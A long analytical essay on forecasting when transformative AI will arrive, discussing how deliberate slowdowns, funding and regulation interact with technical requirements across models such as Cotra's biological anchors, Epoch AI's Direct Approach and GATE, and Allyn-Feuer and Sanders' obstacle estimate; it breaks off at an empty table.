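In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, and the revision drew an objection that applies to every conditional timeline. If regulation delays the technology by 20 years, forecasts that assumed no coordinated slowdown will have left out one of the largest influences on the date, perhaps the largest. Such a delay is plausible, since governments tightly control nuclear power and human cloning, and advanced chips come from factories that cost billions and are hard to hide. Because deliberate slowdowns only make AI later, anyone who treats a date that assumes no slowdown as a prediction will, on average, expect AI too soon.

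The simplest reply to the objection is that a conditional forecast misleads nobody if it states its condition. The objection already includes this point, but people drop conditions easily. The November update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and its assumption appears in brackets further down. Tadepalli, a careful critic, shortens the forecast to "they predict superintelligence in 2027". Until August, the forecasters themselves had not agreed on whether they were making the assumption.

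Another reply is that regulation will come too late or restrict the wrong thing. People may not take the danger seriously until the technology exists, and many of the laws they then pass may restrict its use in workplaces rather than its development. This was easier to believe in 2022. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He has since proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland reports simulations in which such a rule delays TED-AI by several months, so it might count as a substantial slowdown, which forecasters can no longer treat as a remote possibility.

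The AI Futures Project replies that full-speed forecasts are more informative, which is convincing for readers who have some say over the speed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope their forecast's assumption of full-speed development turns out to be wrong. Similarly, a doctor may tell a patient how an illness will develop without treatment. If the doctor factored in the chance that the patient accepts treatment, the prediction would be less useful to the patient in deciding whether to accept it.

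The objection is stronger for forecasts that look further ahead. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a substantial deliberate slowdown begins. The chance of no slowdown in the 13 months to the end of 2027 is about 95%, so leaving slowdowns out changes little. Over 20 years the chance falls to 36%, and over the 44 years to Lifland's 90% date of October 2070 it falls to about one in ten, so that date would assume something very unlikely. The yearly chance is probably higher than 5% at the end of 2026, with a leading company asking for restraint, but assuming no slowdown is still far safer for a forecast about 2027 than for one about 2070.

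Readers who can't influence the speed of development, and have to prepare for whatever happens, need the unconditional forecast. Examples are an electricity company deciding how many power stations to build for 2040 and the education ministry of a country with no AI developers. If the company plans for the full-speed date and a treaty then delays AI by 15 years, it will have paid for power stations long before it needs them. A legislator voting on that treaty needs the full-speed forecast, ideally alongside one that assumes the treaty passes. A safety team at an AI company also needs the full-speed forecast, because it has to be ready even if nobody slows down.

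### Writing the assumption down

"Assuming no slowdown" can mean two things. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them the engineering is easy, and TED-AI arrives before 2028 unless somebody intervenes. In the other 50 it is hard, and TED-AI doesn't arrive by then. In half of the easy futures, alarming demonstrations lead governments to stop the work in time. If a forecaster assumes those interventions don't happen, TED-AI arrives in all 50 easy futures, so its probability is 50%. If the forecaster instead discards the 25 futures with an intervention, TED-AI arrives in 25 of the remaining 75, so its probability is 33%. The first is the full-speed forecast, which answers the legislator's question about what happens if nobody acts. The second is a conditional probability in the mathematical sense, and it is lower because the absence of a slowdown is evidence that AI wasn't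 progressing alarmingly fast.

Readers of a full-speed forecast also need to know how likely a slowdown is. Suppose the full-speed chance that TED-AI arrives by the deadline is 50%, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%. A slowdown can then lower the chance of arrival by at most 20 percentage points, so the actual chance is between 30% and 50%. The forecaster can narrow this range by also giving the unconditional figure.

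Without these numbers it can be hard to tell whether two forecasters disagree. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. Suppose the group's "likely" means 60% at full speed, and the group sees a 25% chance of a slowdown. Its unconditional figure would then be between 45% and 60%, which might match his. Mowshowitz attaches no condition to his figure, but he probably leaves slowdowns out too, since he goes on to say that he would be surprised if "we do nothing to slow down" and nothing close to SAR exists by the end of 2028.

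A complete statement also needs a deadline, because a slowdown in 2031 has no bearing on a forecast for 2027, and a threshold for "substantial". The following wording would cover these points for TED-AI, with invented probabilities:

> There is a 50% chance that, before 1 January 2028, at least one developer will have an AI system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whether or not the developer releases it. This assumes that no company or government deliberately delays the leading developer by more than three months in total before that date. A law, treaty, export control or voluntary pause breaks this assumption if a named panel judges that it caused such a delay. A recession, a war or a chip shortage does not break it, and the 50% already allows for all three. The assumption has an 80% chance of holding until the deadline. With deliberate slowdowns included,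 the chance that a developer will have such a system by then is 40%.

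## Separating what is required from how fast society supplies it

Readers can see from a written assumption which slowdowns a probability leaves out, but not how the forecaster arrived at the probability. Often it comes from one overall impression of engineering, money and politics. Some forecasters instead calculate it with a formula that has separate terms for technical unknowns and social variables. Convergence Analysis splits the calculation into two estimates. E1 is how much computing power current methods would need to produce transformative AI, and E2 is how long people will take to build systems with that much computing power.

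E1 is a technical unknown. E2 is largely social because it depends on how much developers spend, but it also depends on how quickly chips improve. Both estimates assume the scaling hypothesis, the view that neural networks can become arbitrarily capable mainly through more computing power. If the hypothesis is false, current methods may never reach the goal with any amount of computing power, in which case E1 has no answer.

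### The same ignorance at three speeds

Suppose HLMI needs somewhere between 100 and 10,000 times as much effective compute as the largest training run uses today, and nobody can narrow the range. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the waiting time is:

years = log(requirement) / log(yearly growth)

The requirement is a multiple of the effective compute used in today's largest training run, and the growth is the factor by which effective compute rises in a year. The wait in years is the logarithm of the requirement divided by the logarithm of the growth. If the requirement is 100 and the growth is tenfold, the base-10 logarithms are 2 and 1, so the wait is two years.

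| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait if HLMI needs 100 times today's amount | Wait if it needs 10,000 times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | 22.7 years | about 11 years |

The forecaster is equally uncertain about the engineering in all three rows, but that uncertainty spans 2 years in the top row and 11 in the bottom one, so the two sources of uncertainty multiply rather than add. Anyone who says that the technical difficulty is uncertain "by about four years" has already assumed a growth rate, perhaps without noticing. Whatever the growth rate, the late date is always twice as far away as the early one, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice the logarithm of 100.

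Uncertainty about social variables also depends on the technical requirement. If regulation cuts growth from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, it adds about 7 years when HLMI requires a 100-fold increase and about 14 when it requires a 10,000-fold increase. Marta and Henrik, the imaginary forecasters who both put HLMI at 2045, could add a fixed number of years for a two-year ban after which everyone resumes at the old pace. But they couldn't do this for a tax or a spending limit that makes every year's progress smaller, because the delay would grow with the requirement.

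The yearly growth factor for effective compute is the product of the growth factors for spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. For example, effective compute grows 5.2 times in a year when spending doubles, computation per dollar grows 1.3 times and algorithmic efficiency doubles. A forecaster can change one of these factors without changing the others.

### Biological anchors

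The best-known model of this kind is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra asked in what year some developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI). She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors, and she weighted each by how plausible she found it.

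| Anchor | What the training has to match | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with a brain's processing power that learns from feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
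| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | A brain's processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

(The medians come from a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and the weights from Convergence Analysis. The two summaries disagree on some details. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, and Convergence Analysis gives lower medians for several anchors.)

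The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. Cotra also adjusted the biological figures. A brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, but she set the lifetime anchor about 10,000 times higher because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A requirement near 10²⁴ would also have meant that developers could almost afford transformative AI in 2020, which seemed implausible.

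The three neural network anchors differ only in their "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to a system was an improvement. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, the horizon is the length of the sentence, while for running a company it might be months. With a longer horizon, the system needs more experience to test each change, so the required computation rises roughly in proportion. Cotra named the horizon, a purely technical unknown, as her largest source of uncertainty.

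She then projected how quickly developers would close the gap, using three trends.

| Term in the model | Cotra's assumption | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Computation required with 2020 methods | The weighted anchors | Technical |
| Algorithmic progress | The requirement halves every two to three years, down to a limit that depends on the anchor | Mixed |
| Hardware prices | The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling about a millionfold | Mixed |
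| Willingness to spend | Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP | Social |

Hardware prices depend on both technical and social factors, because physics limits how efficient chips can become and investors decide how much chip research and how many factories to fund. Algorithmic progress depends on both for similar reasons. Willingness to spend is the only purely social term, and Cotra based its ceiling on what governments had paid for projects such as the Manhattan Project.

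For each year, the model multiplies spending by computation per dollar to get the computation a developer can afford, then compares that amount with the requirement, which falls as algorithms improve. If 40% of the requirement distribution lies below the affordable amount, the probability for that year is 40%. This gave probabilities of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounded to 2050.

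Cotra used a probability distribution for the requirement but a single projection for what developers could afford. The width of her curve, from a 10% date of 2031 to a 90% date beyond 2100, therefore comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the technical requirement. The tail of late dates doesn't allow for investors losing interest. Cotra also published alternative versions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which examines the forecasts of a colleague who relied on her model, reports that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in her conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in her aggressive one. It isn't possible to tell from those totals alone how much of the difference comes from assumptions about money.

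At Cotra's rates, the formula implies that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year if the requirement halves every 2.5 years and the ceilings don't yet matter. The medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, which developers would take about 13 years to cover at that rate. If spending stopped growing while the other two trends continued, the annual growth factor would fall to 1.7 and they would take 21 years. Even that is probably too few, because chip companies and AI laboratories would do less research if their customers and investors stopped increasing what they pay. Cotra's model leaves out this effect because it treats the trends as independent.

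Cotra thought her probabilities were too high for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles, and too low for late dates, because researchers would by then have found cheaper methods. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review in Astral Codex Ten, judged her premises impressively correct but her forecast date about 20 years too late.

### The Direct Approach

The most obvious weakness of Cotra's method is the comparison with brains. Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and machines may use computation quite differently. In 2023 Epoch AI published a model, the Direct Approach, that keeps Cotra's division between requirement and supply but estimates the requirement from the behaviour of language models. The whole calculation in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* fits in one inequality. Transformative AI is achievable in the first year when:

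algorithmic efficiency × spending × FLOP per dollar > requirement

To find the requirement, Epoch AI imagined a judge who reads scientific text and tries to tell whether a scientist or a machine wrote it. If the judge still can't tell after reading a whole paper, Epoch AI assumes that the machine is as good at the task as the scientist. A typical paper is about 5,600 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Published scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's training computation to its performance, can be used to estimate how many tokens a perfect judge would need. People need more text, and Epoch AI's central guess is 53 times as much. A machine that can fool a person for 5,600 tokens would therefore have to fool a perfect judge for only about 106.

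The factor of 53 describes human readers, but it still belongs on the technical side because nobody decides it. It is also uncertain. Epoch AI took it from a poll of its own staff and calls it perhaps the most subjective input. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied this factor and the length of text a machine must match, and found the forecast fairly sensitive to both. The approach also assumes that a machine that can fool a reader is competent. A paper can read like science and report an experiment that doesn't work, so a critic could reasonably set the requirement higher. But a machine might also do useful science without imitating scientists perfectly, so Epoch AI treats its estimate as an upper bound and shifts the distribution downwards.

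On the supply side, Epoch AI is more open about its uncertainty than Cotra was. It gives ranges for growth in spending and for the largest share of world output that anyone would spend on a single training run. The second range is 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. A computer draws a value for every term, checks when the inequality first holds, and repeats this many times. The probability for a year is the percentage of runs in which the inequality holds that year.

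The resulting curve combines both kinds of uncertainty, but a forecaster can separate them by fixing one input and rerunning the simulation. If she fixes spending at one value, the remaining spread comes from the other terms. Fixing the requirement instead shows how much of the spread comes from uncertainty about spending, hardware and algorithms.

Changing the supply estimates can move the forecast considerably. Convergence Analysis reports a median of 2033 for the Direct Approach, while Epoch AI's page now gives 2029. The most likely reason is a revision in October 2023, when Epoch AI raised its estimates for growth in investment and in algorithmic efficiency. For investment, it switched from the trend in the very largest training runs to the trend in all significant ones. If this revision is the reason, the median moved four years without any new evidence about what transformative AI requires.

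Splitting the calculation can also show where people disagree. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran Epoch AI's model with forecasts of investment and algorithmic progress from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The model still predicted transformative AI by 2070, although the tournament's forecasters gave that less than a 20% chance. They must therefore doubt the model's estimate of what is required, or doubt that meeting the requirement would be enough, since their forecasts of investment and algorithmic progress can't explain the low figure.

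### Progress that depends on research

Cotra and Epoch AI both extrapolated algorithmic progress as a trend over time, which does not separate its technical causes from its social ones. Tom Davidson built models in which progress depends on how much research people do.

One of them, which he called "semi-informative priors", uses almost no information about AI itself. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, Davidson treated AI research as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). This gives a first trial a one in two chance, which is far too high for a new field attempting something very difficult, so Davidson generalised the rule to allow a lower starting chance.

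Suppose the chance of success in the first year of AI research, 1956, was 1 in 300. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of success in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 is about 4%. If each calendar year counts as one trial, funding doesn't affect this result. But a trial can also be a fixed amount of research. If funders paid for twice as much research in those 16 years, there would be 32 trials instead of 16, and the chance would be about 8%. The chance per trial is then the technical unknown, and the number of trials is a social variable.

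Epoch AI's review gives the model's probabilities as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. They are low because Davidson deliberately ignored how capable current systems are. By late 2026 that leaves out a lot of evidence, so the model is more useful for how it divides the question than for its dates.

Davidson's other model follows the economics in more detail, and Epoch AI drew on it for *GATE* (2025), whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. GATE uses an equation of a kind that economists developed to study research and growth:

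growth rate of efficiency = θ × (efficiency)^−φ × (research spending)^λ

Epoch AI applies the same model of research progress separately to hardware and software. Research spending is the social variable. The model's three parameters are technical: λ measures how much extra spending helps, φ measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out, and θ sets the overall scale.

Epoch AI's default for λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget makes efficiency grow only about 10% faster. For software, φ is 0.32, so each doubling of efficiency slows further growth by about 20%. With a frozen budget, software progress would fall to roughly half its original rate after three doublings. To keep the rate constant, funders would have to increase the budget nearly fivefold for each doubling. For hardware, where φ is only 0.077, a budget increase of about 50% per doubling would be enough.

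A disappointing year could result from a cut in funding or a shortage of easy ideas, and the equation has a separate term for each. But the numbers are much less certain than the equation. The value of λ is based largely on data from Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented, and Epoch AI then adjusted it to convert hours of work into dollars. It may not apply to a laboratory training language models.

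The equation also gives a research dollar the same effect whether it pays for a person's work or a highly capable AI's. GATE therefore has no built-in way to represent the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, most of which METR attributed to AI. A modeller could raise θ as AI improves, but would have to estimate by how much.

### Spending as a result

In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, the forecaster sets spending, whereas GATE calculates it. In GATE, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI take over a larger share of the economy's tasks. That raises output, so people have more to invest. GATE takes its requirement for automating every task from Cotra, at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The central figure is some 60 billion times the largest training run when the model starts in 2025.

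To calculate spending, the model needs a rule for how people decide. Epoch AI uses an imaginary planner who directs the whole world economy, knows how much computation automation requires, and chooses investment to give people the most consumption over time. The planner discounts future consumption by 5% a year and has a specified degree of risk aversion. The planner also faces practical limits. For instance, doubling the stock of chips quickly costs far more than doubling it slowly, because a chip factory takes about two years to build.

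Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time.

Actual investment in AI in 2025 was far below the planner's $25 trillion, so the planner is a poor guide to what people do. Epoch AI reads the gap as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. It could equally mean that investors doubt the technology, that they can't capture most of the benefits, or that the model leaves out something important. GATE omits competition between companies, regulation of particular professions and shortages of training data.

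An optional setting deals with one of these problems. When a company improves an algorithm, its competitors soon benefit too, so the company has less reason to pay for the research than society does. Users can make the planner undervalue research by a factor of 2 to 20, with a default of 8. This lowers spending, but the factor is a social variable that the user has to guess. Making spending endogenous therefore replaces one social assumption, about how much people will spend, with several about what they want, what they know and how well they coordinate.

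There is still a good reason to let spending depend on the requirement. If a forecaster using an extrapolative model learns that the requirement is a hundred times lower than she thought, she shortens the wait but leaves the spending trend as it was. But investors would hear the news too, and many would spend more because the reward was closer. In GATE, a lower requirement affects the date both directly and through spending. This means nobody can isolate the technical part of the forecast, because the size of the budget now depends on it. A legislator who wants to know what a spending limit would do is better served by a model that lets her set the spending herself, though GATE users can do something similar by capping the size of training runs or taxing hardware and comparing the results.

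### If a new idea is missing

All these compute-based models could be wrong if human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had, because a thousand times more computing power would then only produce a better version of what exists. Convergence Analysis notes that people who think such a paradigm shift is necessary often expect human-level AI later, because researchers first have to find the new approach. *GATE* concedes that effective compute treats every algorithmic improvement as a reduction in the computing power that tasks require, even though some improvements make new tasks possible without greatly reducing what old ones require.

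Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made a related criticism of Cotra's report, one that implies earlier dates. He argued that future systems may use computation in a qualitatively different way, and that the sudden jump in efficiency would make a smooth projection useless. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the report explicitly does not make. This defence is fair, since the report estimates when one particular route becomes affordable, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know when AI will arrive by any route.

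Cotra's 10% probability that every anchor is too low is the simplest way to allow for a missing idea, but it doesn't estimate when someone might find that idea. A better way is to treat the idea as another ingredient with its own arrival time, and to date the capability by the last ingredient to arrive. Epoch AI's review describes a model that does this for whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain. An emulation needs fast enough computers, a project that can afford them, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience to use the scans. The model samples a date for each and takes the latest, which gives a median of 2064.

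The same method works for HLMI. Suppose it needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and one new idea, which researchers have a 5% chance of finding each year.

| Scenario | Enough compute after | 50% chance of HLMI after |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 3 times a year | 6.3 years | 13.5 years |
| Effective compute grows 9 times a year | 3.1 years | 13.5 years |
| Growth of 3 times a year, but twice as many attempts to find the idea | 6.3 years | 6.8 years |

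Tripling the growth rate in the second scenario doesn't move the median, because HLMI can't arrive until someone finds the missing idea. Paying more people to look for it halves the wait, assuming they don't duplicate one another's work, which they would to some extent. A missing idea therefore changes which social variables matter. In this example, a limit on data centres would barely delay HLMI unless researchers need large experiments to find the idea, whereas a cut in research grants could delay it by years.

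A forecaster who isn't sure whether an idea is missing can average the two cases. If she gives a 40% chance that compute alone is enough, then under the first scenario's growth her probability of HLMI is about 57% after 6.3 years, when the compute becomes available, and reaches 80% after about 21 years. The same framework can represent Yudkowsky's sudden jump as a small chance each year that algorithmic efficiency rises sharply. At growth of 3 times a year, a thousandfold gain would bring the date forward by up to 6.3 years.

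The 5% is the weak point, because nobody has good data on how often researchers find ideas of this importance or on how many are still missing. One attempt at an estimate, which Epoch AI's review calls the insights-based model, counts major AI discoveries since 1945 and assumes they continue at a steady rate. Its median forecast is later than the year 3000. The steady rate doesn't depend on how many people are looking, so the model has no social variable. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted them, they gave this one 3% and Cotra's 50%.

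In another optional setting in GATE, the planner doesn't know whether AI will eventually automate every task or stall at some lower share, perhaps because an idea is missing. The planner may not find out until late. If AI might stall at 60% of tasks, progress up to that point looks the same whether or not it will stall. Until then the planner invests more cautiously, so doubt about a technical fact slows the supply of computing power even if AI can in fact automate every task.

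## Estimating funding, regulation and public resistance

A forecaster can enter a spending limit in the Direct Approach and get a later date, but the model doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to impose that limit. To forecast the effect of social variables, she needs to estimate how likely it is that funding falls, that a government restricts development or that public resistance blocks it, and how much each would slow progress. Researchers have usually tried to estimate the slowing by asking AI experts.

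### What experts expect money to do

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the views of 21 people who attended AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for AGI researchers. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing as a human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. They then gave new estimates, assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year.

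Survey participants' median dates for AI passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, hypothetical funding moved the predictions by only a few years. The size of that effect is hard to interpret because a typing error led some participants to consider $1 billion instead of $100 billion.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the dates. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the survey, reports that many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Several expected massive funding to slow the field by diverting scholars into making money and administration. Several pointed to well-funded projects that had committed to one approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme,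 and some recommended modest grants to many groups instead.

Goertzel and colleagues consider these doubts about funding sincere, since the participants would have gained most from extra money. But people who choose to work on a problem in small groups with little money probably already believe that small groups can solve it. AI Impacts adds that the conference probably attracted people who were optimistic about timing. This could also make funding appear to matter less, because if someone already expects human-level AI soon, funding can bring their predicted date forward by only a few years.

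In effect, these participants thought that an idea was missing and that money would do little to help find it. Developers have since made much of their progress by paying for larger training runs, so this view looks wrong for the methods that now dominate. It could still be right about whatever those methods lack. Because the survey had 21 respondents, it is better evidence of why people disagree about funding than of how many years $100 billion would save.

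AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) later asked about a cut in each input instead of an increase. It had 738 respondents, 17% of the researchers contacted, though each answered only some of the questions. Those asked about the causes of progress estimated how much less AI would have advanced with less of each input. The survey team repeated these questions in 2023, but the 2022 results include the actual medians.

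| Imagined change in the past | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

The results for funding and computing costs are similar when both are expressed as halvings. If costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, computing ends up four times as expensive, so a budget buys a quarter as much, which is equivalent to two halvings. If each halving removes 35% of the remaining progress, the total loss is 58%, almost exactly the median for computing costs. Respondents may have been thinking of both changes mainly as a loss of computing power.

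Taken literally, the 35% means that halving the budget would stretch a 20-year wait to 31 years, because progress would run at 65% of its normal speed. But the respondents imagined a decade-long cut to both academic and industry budgets, and a government that cancelled its research grants would not cut company spending. Epoch AI's default setting in GATE implies a much weaker effect, with halved research spending slowing the growth of efficiency by only about 9%. That figure covers research into better chips and algorithms but not the chips a developer buys for training, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

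The answers also changed from year to year. In 2022 the median loss from halving algorithmic progress was twice the loss from halving researcher effort, but in 2023 the two tied for the smallest loss. A forecaster could use the 35% as a rough starting point and try values from 10% to 60%, but would need another source for the probability of a funding cut.

### Multiplying the obstacles

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the probabilities of social obstacles directly. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK.

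They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and they require people to have deployed it at scale by 2043. They list ten conditions for this and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
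| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| **All five technical conditions** | **1.1%** |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
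| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All five social conditions** | **38%** |
| **All ten conditions** | **0.4%** |

(Nobody decides to have a pandemic, but it belongs with the social conditions here because it affects how fast people can work and not what AGI requires.)

The forecast is low almost entirely for technical reasons. Removing every social obstacle would raise it only from 0.4% to 1.1%, which a reader can't tell from the final figure alone. Calculating the technical and social probabilities separately shows this, and also lets a reader replace either one with their own estimate, at least in principle.

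The boundary between technical and social conditions is debatable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that chip and power production will grow enough, partly because investors may refuse to risk $100 billion or $1 trillion on a speculative technology. If this condition is counted as social, the technical product becomes 2.3% and the social one 17%. The social conditions also mix deliberate choices with accidents. The chance of avoiding derailment by regulation or AI-caused delay is 63%, and the chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics or depressions is 60%. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, as the AI Futures Project's forecast does, removes only regulation and AI-caused delay, which raises the overall estimate from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

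The estimates for war rest on far more evidence than those for regulation. Six superforecasters had given a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this to 36% over 15 years, compared it with other forecasts, and allowed for the chance that rivals would attack a country close to AGI. They estimated a 40% chance of severe war by 2042. They thought such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline, which gave a 30% chance of derailment by war.

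Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give regulation the same 30% chance of derailing AGI, but they call that number a guess. They also give reasons to expect resistance. The public may come to share the contest judges' fears of an existential catastrophe, whose probability the judges put at between 5% and 50%. People may also fear for their jobs or object to creating and deleting intelligent systems at will. These reasons support a probability above zero, but they are as consistent with 10% or 60% as with 30%.

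### Testing the product

Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to do this. They raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because progress towards AGI would alarm people, and lowered their estimate of the risk of natural pandemics because better technology would help prevent them.

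If the five social figures were ordinary probabilities instead, multiplying them would be a mistake whenever the obstacles tend to occur together. The chance of avoiding all five could then be anywhere from 15%, if no two obstacles ever occurred in the same future, to 70%, if regulation and war always occurred together and the smaller obstacles occurred only when they did.

One of the figures, the risk of depression, does seem to be an ordinary probability rather than a conditional one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base it on one depression every 200 years, but the earlier conditions have already ruled out the worst wars and pandemics, which can cause depressions. The error is small, since removing the risk of depression entirely would raise the social product only from 38% to 40%.

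Regulation is harder to estimate because a reader who reaches that condition must already imagine a world with working AGI, cheap robots and a vast expansion of chip factories and power stations. Governments in that world might be frightened into acting, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose, but they would also have issued the permits for all those power stations, which suggests that they wanted the technology. It isn't obvious whether the technical successes should raise or lower the risk of regulation, and few people can have reliable intuitions about a world so different from their own.

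Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If ten conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. But they argue that their conditions are generic enough to cover every realistic route to AGI.

This reply is only partly convincing for the social conditions, because the list contains no event that would speed AI up. A government might pay for a crash programme, or a war might increase military spending on AI, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count war only as a cause of delay. The list also omits some obstacles, such as a collapse in AI investment without a general depression, or court rulings against the use of copyrighted training data. Leaving out events that would speed AI up makes the 38% estimate too low, while leaving out obstacles makes it too high. A forecaster could check the estimate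 by asking someone who hasn't seen the list for the chance that no political or economic event derails AGI before 2043. If that person said 70%, the two could look for the conditions that caused the difference.

The deadline causes a more serious problem, because in this method an event derails AGI merely by delaying it past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the engineering so difficult that they expect AGI, if it arrives in time, will probably arrive in the last five years, when a delay of a few years could make it miss the deadline. A war that delayed AGI by five years would therefore count as derailing it if it would otherwise have arrived in 2040, but not if it would have arrived in 2030.

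So the 38% can't be combined with a more optimistic view of the engineering. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. TED-AI requires neither robots nor a price of $25 an hour, but a forecaster convinced by this estimate would still reject the 1.1%. She would also have to re-estimate every social condition, since most delays that start from an early date would end well before 2043. Even Henrik, who expects HLMI by 2031 without interference, forecasts it after 2043 only because he expects regulation to delay it by 14 years. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving each obstacle a probability and a range of possible delays, which she can apply to any starting date.

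### Asking forecasters about restrictions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were able to use forecasting platforms for war because users had already answered many questions about it. They cite no such forecasts in their discussion of regulation. In *Asking Better Questions*, Dardaman and Gupta (2023) mention a relevant question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether the United States will restrict compute capacity before 2050.

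Even a perfectly accurate probability of restrictions before 2050 would not distinguish a severe limit in 2027 from a mild one in 2049, and only the first could affect a forecast for the next few years. To be useful in a timeline, a question needs an early date and a measurable restriction, such as a law before 2029 that limits how much computing power a company may use for one training run. Forecasters could then separately estimate how far the leading developer would fall behind its earlier schedule if the law passed.

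Questions about the chance of another AI winter mix social and technical causes, because funding and interest might collapse if voters turned against AI or if the technology stopped improving. A forecaster who added the chance of a winter to a model that already allowed for a technical plateau would count the plateau twice. She could avoid this by asking how likely funding is to halve while benchmark results continue to improve.

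### Arguing from other technologies

Where there are no forecasts, the history of other technologies offers some evidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list several that people could have developed or used much more than they did, including nuclear power, human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. People who expect little restraint can point to cars, electricity and computers, which spread with relatively few rules at first.

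| Technology | What happened | Why AI may be different |
|---|---|---|
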